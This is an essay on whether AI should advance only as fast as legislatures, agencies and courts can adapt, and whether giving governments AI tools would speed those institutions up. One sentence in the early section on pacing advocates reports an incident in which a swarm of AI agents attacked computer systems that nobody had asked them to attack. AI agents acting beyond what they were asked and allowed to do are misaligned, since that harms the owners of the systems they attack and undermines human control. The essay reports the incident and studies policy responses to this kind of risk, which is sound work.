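# Using AI to speed up the institutions that are meant to set the pace of AI

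## Why institutions might set the pace of AI, and why they are slow

The pacing rule says that artificial intelligence (AI) should grow in capability no faster than institutions can adapt to it. These institutions are mainly public: legislatures, which pass statutes; regulatory agencies, which turn statutes into detailed rules; and courts, which decide whether the rules stand. Much of their work takes years, while the leading AI companies release better systems every few months. A government that accepts the rule can slow AI down or speed up its institutions. AI is an obvious tool for speeding them up because so much of the work of legislatures and agencies is reading and writing. But producing documents faster doesn't necessarily improve institutions' judgment, and if AI makes institutions faster, the rule may allow AI to advance faster too.

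### Who wants AI to wait, and for what

For years, calls to slow AI came mostly from outside the companies that build it. By the summer of 2026, co-founders and chief scientists at those companies were making them too, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was among them, The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", partly to strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted the letter's careful wording. The signatories held that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development across the whole frontier and asked the US government to support an international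 effort to build them, but left open when they should be used.

By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk and would give the public time to deliberate.

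Advocates of pacing disagree about what AI should wait for. Amodei mainly wants it to wait for safety engineering. Similarly, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws want the companies to work together until progress on safety has overtaken the race for capability, according to their statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability get built, without specifying what they should wait for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. He thinks those limits can rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

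Leicht (2026) states the pacing rule most plainly in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, which says that AI development should speed up while security and resilience look adequate and slow down when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Leicht adds that nobody yet knows how to apply this rule. Amodei's test might allow a faster pace where the pacing rule would not, for example if safety research advanced quickly while Congress did not act.

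Some people want to do much more than limit the pace of AI. Over 50,000 signed a letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, written by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risk, as the AI Safety Newsletter reported. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that stopping or pausing is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Others want fewer limits. The US federal government opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI because it worried that regulation would discourage development, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

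In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to the people who offer to manage it. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If he is right that the companies should not police themselves, the obvious alternative is public institutions, but the argument over who should set the pace began because those institutions are slow.

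### The pacing problem

Scholars of technology law have long called the gap between fast-changing technology and slow-changing law the "pacing problem". The pacing rule is one proposed answer to it. In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) trace the idea to work by David Collingridge in 1980 and by Gary Marchant and colleagues in 2011. In the dilemma named after Collingridge, a government can easily shape a technology while it is young but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is part of the economy and too expensive to change. Acting faster does not solve this, because a legislature that acts within a week of an invention still cannot foresee its effects.

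In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic foresaw grave risks but could not tell what form they would take. A law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. So the company backed laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and left stricter rules for later. He now worries that governments' first moves are at least a year late. He grants, though, that legislatures are often slow for good reason, because governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily.

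Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review guided by over 100 experts, that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. In the year before the review appeared in February 2026, the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew from under ten minutes to about half an hour, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

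Rules can also become outdated. Some governments decide which models need stricter risk management by the amount of computing power used to train them. That measure was reasonable when regulators chose it, but developers have since found that they can improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer on each question after training, which a training threshold does not count. Regulators therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they risk entrenching a measure that does not work, but if they wait for proof, they leave people exposed in the meantime.

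### Asymmetric acceleration

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates a much wider gap with a thought experiment that compresses everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 into ten years. The first non-stop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925 and the first footprints on the moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis, which took thirteen days in 1962, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, the decision would have been quite different and far riskier.

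Faster technological progress causes trouble when other things don't speed up with it, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. People do not think or learn faster when technology advances faster, and many institutions keep to rigid schedules. If everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, the same events would happen, only sooner. Speeding up technology alone has the same effect as slowing down everything that doesn't keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century that unfolds at its ordinary speed while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

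The tenfold figure is a forecast. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the AI equivalent could grow about 25-fold a year, because the hardware available to run models grows 2.5-fold and the models become about ten times cheaper to run. Once AI supplies as much research effort as people do, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate, and a century of technological progress could happen in less than a decade. They expect mathematics and computer science to move fastest, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments to lag. A reader who doubts the forecast can still accept the argument, since a smaller but lasting difference in speed between technology and institutions has the same effect in a milder form. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might help decision-makers significantly, but they still expect human brains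 and institutional timetables to be the bottleneck.

### How an agency makes a rule and Congress makes a statute

If Congress told the Commerce Department to set testing standards for the most capable AI models, the department would normally use notice-and-comment rulemaking, which dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, so its lawyers first work out what Congress authorised. Staff then gather evidence from research, company data and the people the rule would bind. They write a draft, an explanation of their reasoning and, for the most costly rules, a comparison of costs and benefits. Drafts of significant rules then go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House unit that reviews them and consults other departments. The office normally has up to 90 days for its review under a 1993 executive order.

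Next the agency publishes its proposal and invites comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 60 days. It must consider them and answer the significant ones in writing. If it then changes the text too much, a court may find that the final rule is not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, and the agency has to publish again and take new comments. This is a problem for AI rules, because the models may well change during the comment period. The revised text goes back to the White House office for a second review. A major rule generally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication, which gives Congress time to consider striking it down. Opponents then sue, and judges decide whether the agency stayed within its statute and reasoned sensibly from the evidence. They can void the rule or send it back.

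The official periods in this sequence (two reviews of 90 days, 60 days for comments, 60 days before the rule takes effect) add up to 300 days. The rest of the time is spent gathering evidence, writing, answering comments and litigating. AI could plausibly help with much of that, but it cannot shorten a 60-day comment period, which exists so that people outside government can learn of a rule and object to it. Agencies may skip the comment period when they have "good cause", as in an emergency, but courts read that exception narrowly.

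A statute follows a less predictable path. A member introduces a bill, and a committee may hold hearings, amend it and vote on it. The House and the Senate must then pass the same text, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The president signs or vetoes the bill, and a two-thirds vote in each chamber overrides a veto. Congress does not have to vote on a bill at all, and a bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress dies.

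### The frontier AI bills of December 2026

Drafting has caused little of the recent delay in Washington. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a framework for overseeing advanced AI (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They had released the discussion draft only about seven weeks earlier. But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Senate had three more bills, including a ban on superintelligence and an AI "kill switch" bill, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

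On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none of which had become law: a revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had not put his name to; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The SAFE AI Act was also drafted quickly, as the three representatives had announced an outline of AI safety legislation only on 19 November (Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

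All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before each release, while the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pacing. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow.

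The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed. Most of the Act's other measures would start 18 months later, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. If the new Congress enacted the SAFE AI Act in its first month, most of it would take effect in the middle of 2028.

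The executive branch has moved faster. Fortune reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of a model after officials assessed its capabilities. In December a White House body, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. A government can restrain a particular company quickly and with little public argument, but rules that bind everyone take far longer, and much of the extra time is spent arguing about them.

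### Four tools for faster institutions

Four tools might shorten parts of this process. In AI-assisted drafting, officials use a language model to write the first version of a bill, a rule or a reply to comments. In automated policy analysis, they use one to summarise research, sort comments or estimate what a measure would do. A regulatory sandbox lets firms try a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed, so the regulator can learn before writing permanent rules. A sunset clause ends a law or rule on a set date unless the responsible body renews it, so that body must reconsider provisions that changes in the technology may have made outdated.

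Drafting and analysis both rely on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Bengio and colleagues point out that this training objective only partly matches the goal of giving people accurate information. A made-up court case can continue a sentence as plausibly as a real one, and a model may present it in the same confident tone.

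## What it means for an institution to adapt faster

An agency that uses a language model to draft a regulation in an afternoon instead of a month may not adapt any faster, because drafting is a small part of adapting. For the pacing rule, adaptation speed is how quickly an institution notices a change, understands it, decides on a response and puts the response into effect.

### Output speed, judgement and legitimacy

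People who want faster institutions may want any of three things: output speed, judgement or legitimacy. Output speed is how quickly an institution produces documents and formal decisions, whatever their quality. Judgement is its ability to make decisions that are right given the evidence, and to notice and correct wrong ones. A decision is legitimate when the people bound by it have reason to accept it and do accept it. Of the three, language models most directly increase output speed, which is also the easiest to measure.

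Suppose an agency issues 20 rules a year and gets one in ten wrong. If AI lets it issue 200 a year at the same error rate, it will make 20 bad rules a year instead of two. If its staff and the courts can repair five a year, they could fix every bad rule before, but now 15 more go unrepaired each year. The agency may still do more good than before if most of the extra rules deal with harms that nobody had regulated, but it is adapting well only if it can also correct mistakes faster.

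Something similar happened in the UK, where the Home Office (the interior ministry) decides asylum claims. To clear a backlog, it relaxed its recruitment and hired some people ill-suited to complex decisions, according to the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025). The auditors concluded that this harmed the quality of decisions and made more work for the tribunals. In the year to May 2025, 42% of the decisions officials sampled had significant or failing errors. Speed is probably not the only cause, since caseworkers also had poor data and more than a third of them left in 2024–25.

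How fast an institution adapts depends on how quickly it fixes its mistakes as well as how quickly it decides. In an invented example, a slow agency needs three years to issue a rule and three months to fix a bad one, while a quick agency needs one year to issue a rule and four years to fix it. When both get the rule right the first time, the quick agency delivers it two years sooner. When both get it wrong, the slow agency has a good rule in place after three and a quarter years and the quick one after five. If both are equally likely to err, the slow agency does better on average only when more than about 53% of first attempts are wrong. That error rate is high, though perhaps not for rules about a technology whose effects nobody can yet foresee. An agency that issued and fixed rules quickly would do better than either, so making rules easier to reverse may be worth as much as writing them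 faster.

An agency has also failed to adapt if it decides well but nobody obeys, because its response never took effect. The agency may lack legitimacy, for instance because companies think it ignored them, or its enforcement may be weak. The UK, for example, often cannot remove people whose asylum claims it has refused, because they lack identity documents or their home countries will not take them back, and better-reasoned refusals would not change that. People may also obey a rule out of fear when they have no good reason to accept it, so compliance alone does not prove legitimacy, and political theorists disagree about what does.

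### The limiting stage

The limiting stage of a process is the one that sets its total length once the other stages have become faster. Suppose a hypothetical rule takes 48 months: 10 for drafting, 8 for analysis, 10 for review, 12 for comments and replies, and 8 for litigation. If AI makes drafting ten times faster, drafting takes one month and the whole process takes 39 months, a saving of 19%. If drafting and analysis took no time, the process would still take 30 months, and the agency would be only 1.6 times as fast.

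Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if work that takes up a fraction *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Drafting and analysis take 18 of the 48 months, so *p* is 0.375, and the whole process can never become more than 1.6 times faster, however large *s* is. To do better, the agency has to shorten other stages. If AI could also write all the replies to comments instantly, and the comment period itself lasts two months, 20 months would be left, nearly all of it review and litigation.

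This calculation is optimistic because it covers only one rule, and in practice many rules pass through the same reviewers. If a review office can handle 10 rules a month and agencies with faster drafting start sending it 20, the queue grows by 10 a month. After a year, 120 rules are waiting and a new one waits 12 months for review, which is longer than the nine months the agency saved on drafting.

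### What happened when one step got faster

Software development is the best-measured example. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the later output of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, including agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved changes to code), but they worked on only 50% more projects, and releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, points out that the release figure leaves out the unsupervised agents, which cannot release software themselves.

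Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that follows the writing of code, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so neither can easily replace the other. In a standard model with that elasticity and, for illustration, equal weight on each input, unlimited code would raise the output of the next stage by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

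In four app marketplaces, new apps multiplied, but people's total use of apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. Either many of the new apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the data don't show which. The gap between early gains and final results may be smaller or larger in rulemaking than in software. AI is more advanced at coding than at most work, so an agency might gain less at the start of the process, but it also has more stages that the law requires people to carry out.

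When a later step is overloaded, an institution can let the queue grow. This happened in the UK, where people appealed to a tribunal after the Home Office refused their asylum claims. The backlog of first decisions was 64,426 in official figures for 2025, down from 124,802, according to the Morning Star's *Faster asylum decisions have slashed application backlog but driven surge in appeals*. But the tribunal's caseload had already reached 73,000 by March 2025, almost five times its 2019–20 level, according to the National Audit Office's *Four critical requirements needed for a fair efficient asylum system*.

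Reviewers can also look less closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though the paper warns that this measure misses slower damage.

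The remaining option is to restrict what comes in. arXiv is a free repository where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them, and volunteers screen the submissions. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced the cap as a stopgap to give arXiv time to improve its moderation. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media (2026) that a flood of weak papers could delay good ones by days or weeks. The cap does not limit the total, which rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

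The cap limits authors to a rate that arXiv's moderators can manage, so it is a small pacing rule. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science arXiv publishes now depends on how much time volunteers can spare, when it should depend on how much science is being done. Critics of pacing AI could similarly object that if an institution is slow for bad reasons, a rule that makes everyone wait for it spreads the harm from its inefficiency.

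### Delay by accident and delay on purpose

Whether that complaint is fair depends on why the institution is slow. Programmers are having the same argument about code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck keeping AI from delivering its benefits and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that humans must not review code.

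Some delays in legislatures and agencies are deliberate. During a comment period, an agency hears objections and may learn what it has missed. Legislatures debate a bill in several readings, often on different days, so that opponents can organise and supporters can have second thoughts. Appeals let someone other than the original decision-maker correct a mistake. A House of Lords committee reviewed laws that governments had hurried through Parliament and argued that governments should do this only in exceptional circumstances, according to the UK Parliament's *Constitution Committee sets out fast-track legislation proposals* (2009). One of its cases was the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which Parliament passed within weeks after a series of attacks. When courts convicted owners of banned types of dog, the Act required them to order the dogs destroyed. Parliament did not give judges discretion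 over this until 1997.

Many other delays benefit nobody. Pahlka (2024), a former US deputy chief technology officer, told a Senate committee that technologists who wanted to work for the government could wait nine months or longer to be hired. California's unemployment insurance had nearly 10,000 pages of regulations, and a claims processor with 17 years' experience still called himself "the new guy". In another case, a software component was holding up a satellite programme that was already years late. Officials wrongly believed that Congress required the component. Guidance under a 1996 law had mentioned it as an example, and cautious officials at each level below had turned that example into a requirement.

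AI could search those 10,000 pages in seconds, but Pahlka thinks relying on it for that would be dangerous in the long run, because the rules could become too complex for any person to follow. She would rather use AI to suggest what to cut, and have Congress cut it.

Most stages mix both kinds of delay. The 60-day comment period is deliberate, but the months staff spend sorting the comments are mostly friction. The right to appeal an asylum decision is also deliberate, but nobody intended the shortage of judges that makes appellants wait. In the invented 48-month example, the ten months of review might consist of three months in which a reviewer reads the rule and seven in which the file waits in a queue. That queue would shorten with more reviewers but lengthen if staff drafted rules faster.

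A rough way to tell a deliberate delay from a backlog is to ask who would lose something if the delay disappeared. If a rule took effect the day it was proposed, the people it binds would lose their chance to object. If a file spent no time in a queue, hardly anyone would lose anything. The test is imperfect because people also exploit deliberate delays. The National Audit Office notes that some people with no right to asylum use repeated submissions and appeals to put off their removal, though others have new evidence. Companies can also use comments and lawsuits to postpone a rule they don't expect to defeat. A government could discourage that abuse without abolishing the right to object.

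### Measuring adaptation speed

A sound measure of how fast an institution adapts would be the time from when a harm begins to when a correction has worked. Suppose criminals start using a new AI model for fraud in January. The regulator notices in May and issues a rule in November, the rule takes effect the following March, and fraud falls in June. The regulator took 17 months. Publishing five guidance notes that nobody followed would have raised its document count from one to six without shortening that time.

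Recording the date of each step would also show where the time went. In this example, the regulator took four months to notice the fraud, and no drafting tool would have shortened that delay. The record should also include how often and how quickly the regulator reverses its decisions, and whether the people bound by a rule comply with it or successfully challenge it in court.

A measure of an institution's speed must include unfinished cases as well as completed ones. Bancroft reported in *Thousands of asylum claims unresolved after three years* that, of 5,000 people who claimed asylum in the UK in January 2023, 56% had no final outcome by September 2025. An average over completed cases would leave these people out and make the system look faster than it is. The National Audit Office wants the government to publish indicators of outcomes and quality alongside efficiency.

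Document counts become even less reliable when officials have to meet them as targets, a problem known as Goodhart's law. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the target was the number of code changes merged per engineer. Developers nearly doubled it within ten months, and most of the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces or working extra days. Even with no cheating, the count missed the important fact that people were examining much less of the code.

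Timing how long institutions take to correct harms has drawbacks too. A harm may fade for reasons unrelated to the regulator. Regulators have no date to start timing from when a catastrophe has not happened, and many advocates of pacing worry most about catastrophes. They could time their responses to smaller incidents and drills, but these may be poor guides to a crisis. If corrections take three years, a government setting next year's limit on AI also has to rely on how its institutions performed several years ago, before they adopted the newest tools. Document counts are available every month, so officials will be tempted to use them instead.

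## The case for giving governments AI so that they can keep up

The argument for giving governments AI starts from the claim that AI makes companies and researchers faster. A government that doesn't use it falls behind them, and one that falls far enough behind cannot oversee AI, because it can neither follow what the companies are doing nor respond in time. So governments should start adopting AI early. This responds directly to asymmetric acceleration by trying to speed up the side that isn't keeping up. The argument also assumes, less obviously, that adopting AI would close the gap and that the side effects would not cancel the benefit.

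*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) makes this case at length for the US federal government. Vaintrob is a researcher at Forethought, which also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment about the compressed century.

The least contentious part of the argument is that AI can make companies faster, though the gains depend on the task. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment with over 750 management consultants. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and produced work of over 40% higher quality, but AI could make them worse at tasks beyond its abilities.

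### How far behind the US government is

When Vaintrob wrote in April 2025, private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that would do most of the work of regulating AI. She also cited surveys in which public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did, but the surveys measured different things. In one, 12% of IT decision-makers said their organisation had adopted generative AI. In the other, 28% of adults said they used it for work, which many people do with tools their employer has never adopted.

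She expected the gap to widen. Agencies have old computer systems, scattered data, slow purchasing and too few technical staff, and officials gain little by taking risks. She added that if AI improves at an increasing rate, a government that stays the same length of time behind will fall further behind in capability. Suppose the longest task that AI can do doubles every year, and an agency runs two years behind a company. When the company's AI can do one-hour tasks, the agency's can do 15-minute tasks. Two years later, the company's can do four-hour tasks and the agency's can do one-hour tasks. The gap has grown from 45 minutes to three hours, but the company's AI can still do tasks four times as long as the agency's can. If an overseer needs only a fixed fraction of a company's ability, the agency is no worse off than before.

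Figures published in 2026 suggest that public-sector workers use AI about as widely as private-sector workers. By the end of 2025, 43% of public-sector employees used it at least a few times a year, against 41% in the private sector, according to Gallup polling in Semafor's *More employees are using AI, survey finds*. The public-sector figure had been 17% in mid-2023, Smart Cities Dive reported. Frequent use was slightly lower in the public sector, at 21% against about a quarter. The poll covered state as well as federal workers, so it is weaker evidence about the federal government alone. The sectors differ more in whether employers have a plan for AI. Allwork.Space's *Government Workers Are Rapidly Embracing AI* (2026) reports that 37% of public-sector workers said their organisation had a defined AI strategy, against 53% of private-sector workers.

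Federal agencies must also publish lists of the ways they use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, excluding the Defense Department. The total rose by 69% in 2025, but NASA alone went from 18 uses to 425. NASA told FedScoop that it had mainly changed what it reported (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the rise was about 50%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from a lower 2024 total. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as uses of AI. Of the uses for which agencies reported a stage of development, nearly 60% were still pilots or at an earlier stage.

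Government employees in general no longer use AI much less than other people. But oversight depends on how the agencies that would regulate AI compare with the companies that build it, and there the government still looks weak. It advertised 318 jobs that called for AI skills in 2024. From the start of 2025 until Brookings reported in April 2026, it advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Most of the largest agencies have each given a chatbot to 10,000 employees, but that doesn't replace people who can tell whether a company's safety tests are any good.

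### Three reasons not to wait

Vaintrob argues that AI may cause emergencies that are too fast and too technical for a government working at its normal speed to handle. She imagines the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) testing new AI systems rapidly, export-control officials monitoring compliance automatically, and legislators using tools that check a bill against existing statutes and look for compromises. Agencies would have to start preparing well before an emergency, because they need time to buy the tools, train staff and update sensitive systems.

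If governments lack the will to regulate AI more than the skill, that weakens the case for giving them drafting tools much more than the case for giving them testing and monitoring tools. The frontier AI bills of 2026 are partial evidence of a lack of will, since their sponsors produced drafts within weeks and Congress has passed none of them. AI cannot provide the votes to pass them, but someone would have to carry out any law that did pass. CAISI, for example, could not enforce the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth unless it could measure capabilities about as quickly as companies increase them.

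Even a good monitoring tool may not make an agency respond faster. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI model helped it notice fraudulent firms sooner. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the model's warnings, so it followed up late and inconsistently and did not stop the fraud any sooner.

Vaintrob also worries about who gains power if the government is slow to adopt AI. Groups that use AI well could make enormous profits, use the money to gain influence, and lobby with AI's help. Power could also shift within government, towards whichever bodies adopt AI first. An executive department with good AI tools might take over work from a legislature that had none.

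However, adopting AI makes a government dependent on the industry it needs to regulate, because it buys much of its AI from that industry. Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies gave details. An agency that cannot do its work without a company's model has a reason to go easy on that company. Vaintrob acknowledges this and suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it. She also thinks a government without experienced staff would be easier for companies to influence, which is a stronger argument for hiring experts than for buying more AI.

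Her remaining reason is that a government that puts off adopting AI may end up rushing it. Agencies that start now can test systems, learn from small failures and build some tools themselves. Those that wait may have to adopt AI during a crisis, when the systems are more capable and more dangerous to deploy untested, and fewer companies may be selling them. This is plausible, but she argues for it without citing cases.

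An agency can deploy AI too fast even while it is slow to learn how to use it well, and some agencies seem to be hurrying already, without a crisis. An IT official at the Agriculture Department said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop to check what the AI does (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). In 2025, agencies left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the deployed AI uses that they classed as high-impact, according to Brookings. The safeguards may still exist, but nobody outside the agencies can check. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring high-impact uses up to minimum standards or stop them. Around that deadline, several agencies edited their lists of AI uses, in some cases removing the high-impact label, FedScoop reported.

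### How to adopt AI without rushing

Vaintrob herself warns about haste. Whoever controls a government's AI systems might use them to steer decisions or reach sensitive data. Automated military systems could escalate a conflict. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Government demand would probably also attract more investment into AI, leaving less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems. She therefore thinks it unhelpful to ask whether adoption in general should go faster or slower, and prefers to judge each measure by its effect on both speed and safety.

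Some measures help with both, such as simpler purchasing, better data systems and more technical staff. The obstacles can be mundane. Agencies begin budgeting a year and a half before the financial year starts, so they must guess what AI will be able to do by then. Brookings notes that approval to survey the public about a new tool can take six to nine months under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Purchasing also involves trade-offs, such as whether the agency or the vendor takes the lead. GAO, Congress's audit office, recommends in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that agencies collect and apply the lessons of earlier purchases.

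Hiring technical staff could backfire if the people who understand AI best are also the keenest to build it quickly. The Trump administration's US Tech Force, for example, brings in technologists from industry and elsewhere for two years, and a recruit may expect to return to a company that the government regulates. Brookings wants agencies to deal with such conflicts of interest and to offer technologists proper careers in the civil service. Permanent staff would have less reason to please a future employer, though they might still favour faster AI out of conviction. But without any technical staff, officials would have to rely on the companies' own accounts of what their systems can do.

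Vaintrob wants a short list of strong safeguards that agencies can follow with little effort and, where possible, automatically. Agencies drop burdensome rules when they are short of time, which is when the rules matter most. She would require testing before high-stakes uses and keep qualified people ready to take over if a system fails. She would focus adoption efforts on the agencies that matter most for AI and security, such as NIST.

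She also proposes fallback plans. Independent auditors, institutions in countries such as the UK and the AI companies themselves might take over parts of the federal government's role if it remains largely ineffective. If the government instead adopts AI in a panic, standby teams of experts could join agencies at short notice with tools they had already tested. The first plan might preserve some judgement about AI, but it would lose legitimacy, since a private auditor has much less standing than an elected government to tell a company to stop.

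### Which tools should come first

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which Vaintrob wrote with Owen Cotton-Barratt, is about choosing which kinds of AI to speed up. It concerns existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or to its long-term future, and proposes three groups of tools:

- Epistemic tools help people see problems coming and work out what is true. Examples are forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers.
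- Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. An AI negotiator could search for terms that every side prefers to a race, and an AI inspector could check compliance with a treaty without leaking the secrets it saw.
- Risk-targeted tools deal with a particular danger, for instance by detecting new pathogens, protecting AI models from theft or automating research on AI safety.

The coordination tools are the most directly relevant to the pacing rule. Companies or countries that would each slow down if the others did may fail to agree because they can't check whether the others are keeping their promises.

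Developers can make such tools available sooner by collecting specialised training data, such as records of past decisions that went wrong, and by building tests that show whether a tool is improving. They can improve a model's scaffolding, the software around it that gives it tools and organises its work, and persuade companies and governments to devote computing power to the task. Developers can also remove obstacles unrelated to AI, such as a clumsy interface or a lack of trust among likely users.

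Forethought thinks people might advance an important tool by a few weeks or months if companies already want to sell it, and perhaps by years if it is neglected, but not by decades. A few months could still matter if they change the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose attackers will have an AI that finds flaws in software in month 12, and defenders will have one that repairs them in month 14. Bringing the defensive tool forward by three months would remove the two months of exposure. If defenders would otherwise get theirs in month 24, the same effort would cut the exposure only from twelve months to nine. The argument is therefore strongest where protection and danger would otherwise arrive close together, which is hard to know in advance.

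The case rests on differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 proposal that society should advance protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Society can do this by speeding up the former or by slowing down the latter, as the pacing rule does with AI. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) favours speeding up protection because one team can build a useful tool without anyone's permission, while a developer who holds back may lose the work to a competitor. Speeding up protection also provokes less opposition. The two approaches are compatible, since a government could limit the most capable models while paying for better defences.

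Building protective tools might speed up AI in general, which would defeat the purpose. According to the appendices, this risk varies by tool. A negotiation tool contributes little to core AI research. It might hasten AI by attracting investment or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, but either effect should be small. For tools with a larger effect, the approach in the appendices is to weigh the benefit of having them earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if it did without them and AI arrived later. This comparison is sensible, but the appendices include no estimates for either side. It is least reassuring for automated safety research, one of the most valuable tools on the list, because methods that automate safety research may also help automate capabilities research.

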